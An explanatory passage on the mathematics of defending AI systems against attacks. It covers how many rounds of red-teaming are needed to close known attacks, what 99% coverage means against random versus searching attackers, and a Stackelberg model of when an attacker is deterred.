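Closing every attack may take a long time. With 1,000 attacks and a 5% chance of discovering each in any round, average coverage reaches 99% after 90 rounds. Majumdar and Chavan show that ln(N/δ)/ε rounds are enough for the defender to close all N attacks with probability 1 − δ, where ε is the chance of discovering each attack in a round. For a 90% chance of closing all 1,000, that is 185 rounds, about twice as many as for 99% average coverage.

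Repairs that stop a whole family of related attacks make the process much faster. In one example in the paper, each round tests one attack chosen at random. With 1,000 separate attacks, stopping them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks form 100 families of ten and one repair stops a whole family, it takes about 520 rounds.

The theorem also depends on the set of attacks staying fixed. AI systems gain new tools and accept longer inputs, which makes new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the defender can still eventually stop each attack, but may never have stopped them all at once. For example, if one new attack appears in each round and takes one round to stop, the defender eventually stops every attack but always has one left to deal with.

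The other assumptions also failed in the trials. In Heldt and colleagues' tests, a different exploit sometimes worked after the original had stopped. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, one system sometimes restored the original, vulnerable program because it wrongly attributed a slowdown caused by another program to a sound replacement. An evaluator who checks only the newest repair would miss this kind of setback. Majumdar and Chavan recommend rerunning every known attack after each update, along with harmless inputs to check that the defense hasn't started to block everything.

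### When 99% coverage is enough

The value of 99% coverage depends on how attackers choose what to try. If q(x) is the chance that an attacker's next attempt uses attack x, the attempt's chance of success is the sum of q(x) over the residual set, meaning the attacks that still work. This is 1 minus coverage, or 1%, for an attacker who picks uniformly at random from all possible attacks, but 100% for one who knows which attacks still work, as long as any do.

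The table assumes 1,000 possible attacks. The random attacker may repeat an attack, while the searching attacker tries them in random order, without repeats, until one works.

| Coverage | Open attacks | Random attacker, 1 attempt | Random attacker, 10 attempts | Random attacker, 100 attempts | Average attempts for a search to find an open attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 10% | 65% | almost 100% | 10 |
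| 99% | 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 91 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 501 |

Against an attacker who makes one random attempt and moves on, raising coverage from 90% to 99% prevents nine out of ten of the remaining breaches. Much automated crime works this way, with the attacker sending the same few attacks to thousands of companies. Coverage can prevent even more breaches than the table indicates if the defender blocks the most common attacks first.

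Coverage of 99% only delays an attacker who searches for gaps. The search takes 91 attempts on average instead of ten, and once it succeeds, the attacker can reuse the gap until the defender closes it. If 10,000 companies run the same software with the same ten gaps, one search is enough for all of them. Going from 99% to 99.9% makes the search about five times longer, but the attacker still finds a gap.

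Whether the delay helps the defender depends on what searching costs and on what the defender does in the meantime. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. The defender first pays for a rate m of finding flaws and a rate μ of repairing the system after a break-in. The attacker sees both rates and chooses how much effort to put into searching. The two sides then race to find one vulnerability.

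The attacker's best choice is not to search at all when

mμ ≥ vr/c

where v is what the attacker gains per unit of time inside the system, r is how productive its search is and c is the cost of each unit of effort. Below this threshold, the attacker gets in with probability 1 − √(mμc/(vr)). In the paper's standard example, m, μ, r and c are all 1 and v is 4, so the attacker gets in half the time. If the defender doubles either rate, the chance falls to 29%. If the defender doubles both, the attacker stays away.

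A defender can therefore be safe from a profit-seeking attacker even when some attacks would still work, which a coverage score can't show. But the threshold rises with v, so a defense that deters a thief may not deter a government. Full deterrence may also cost the defender more than the losses it would prevent. Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers for illustration and didn't fit them to real attacks. Their game also has only one vulnerability, so it doesn't cover an attacker who loses one race and looks for another vulnerability.

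Defenses can also be compared by how long the attacker stays in, which the model calculates but the trials did not measure. In one example, searching costs the attacker a quarter as much as before. The attacker gets in 58% of the time whether the defender can invest only in finding flaws or also in faster repair. But the average time under the attacker's control, counting cases without a break-in as zero, is 0.58 units for the first defender and 0.25 for the second. A trial that recorded only intrusions would show no difference between the two defenses. Balassone and colleagues recommend that future trials measure the time to each outcome for both sides. Their own success counts do not distinguish a host that the attacker held for one minute from one held for fourteen.
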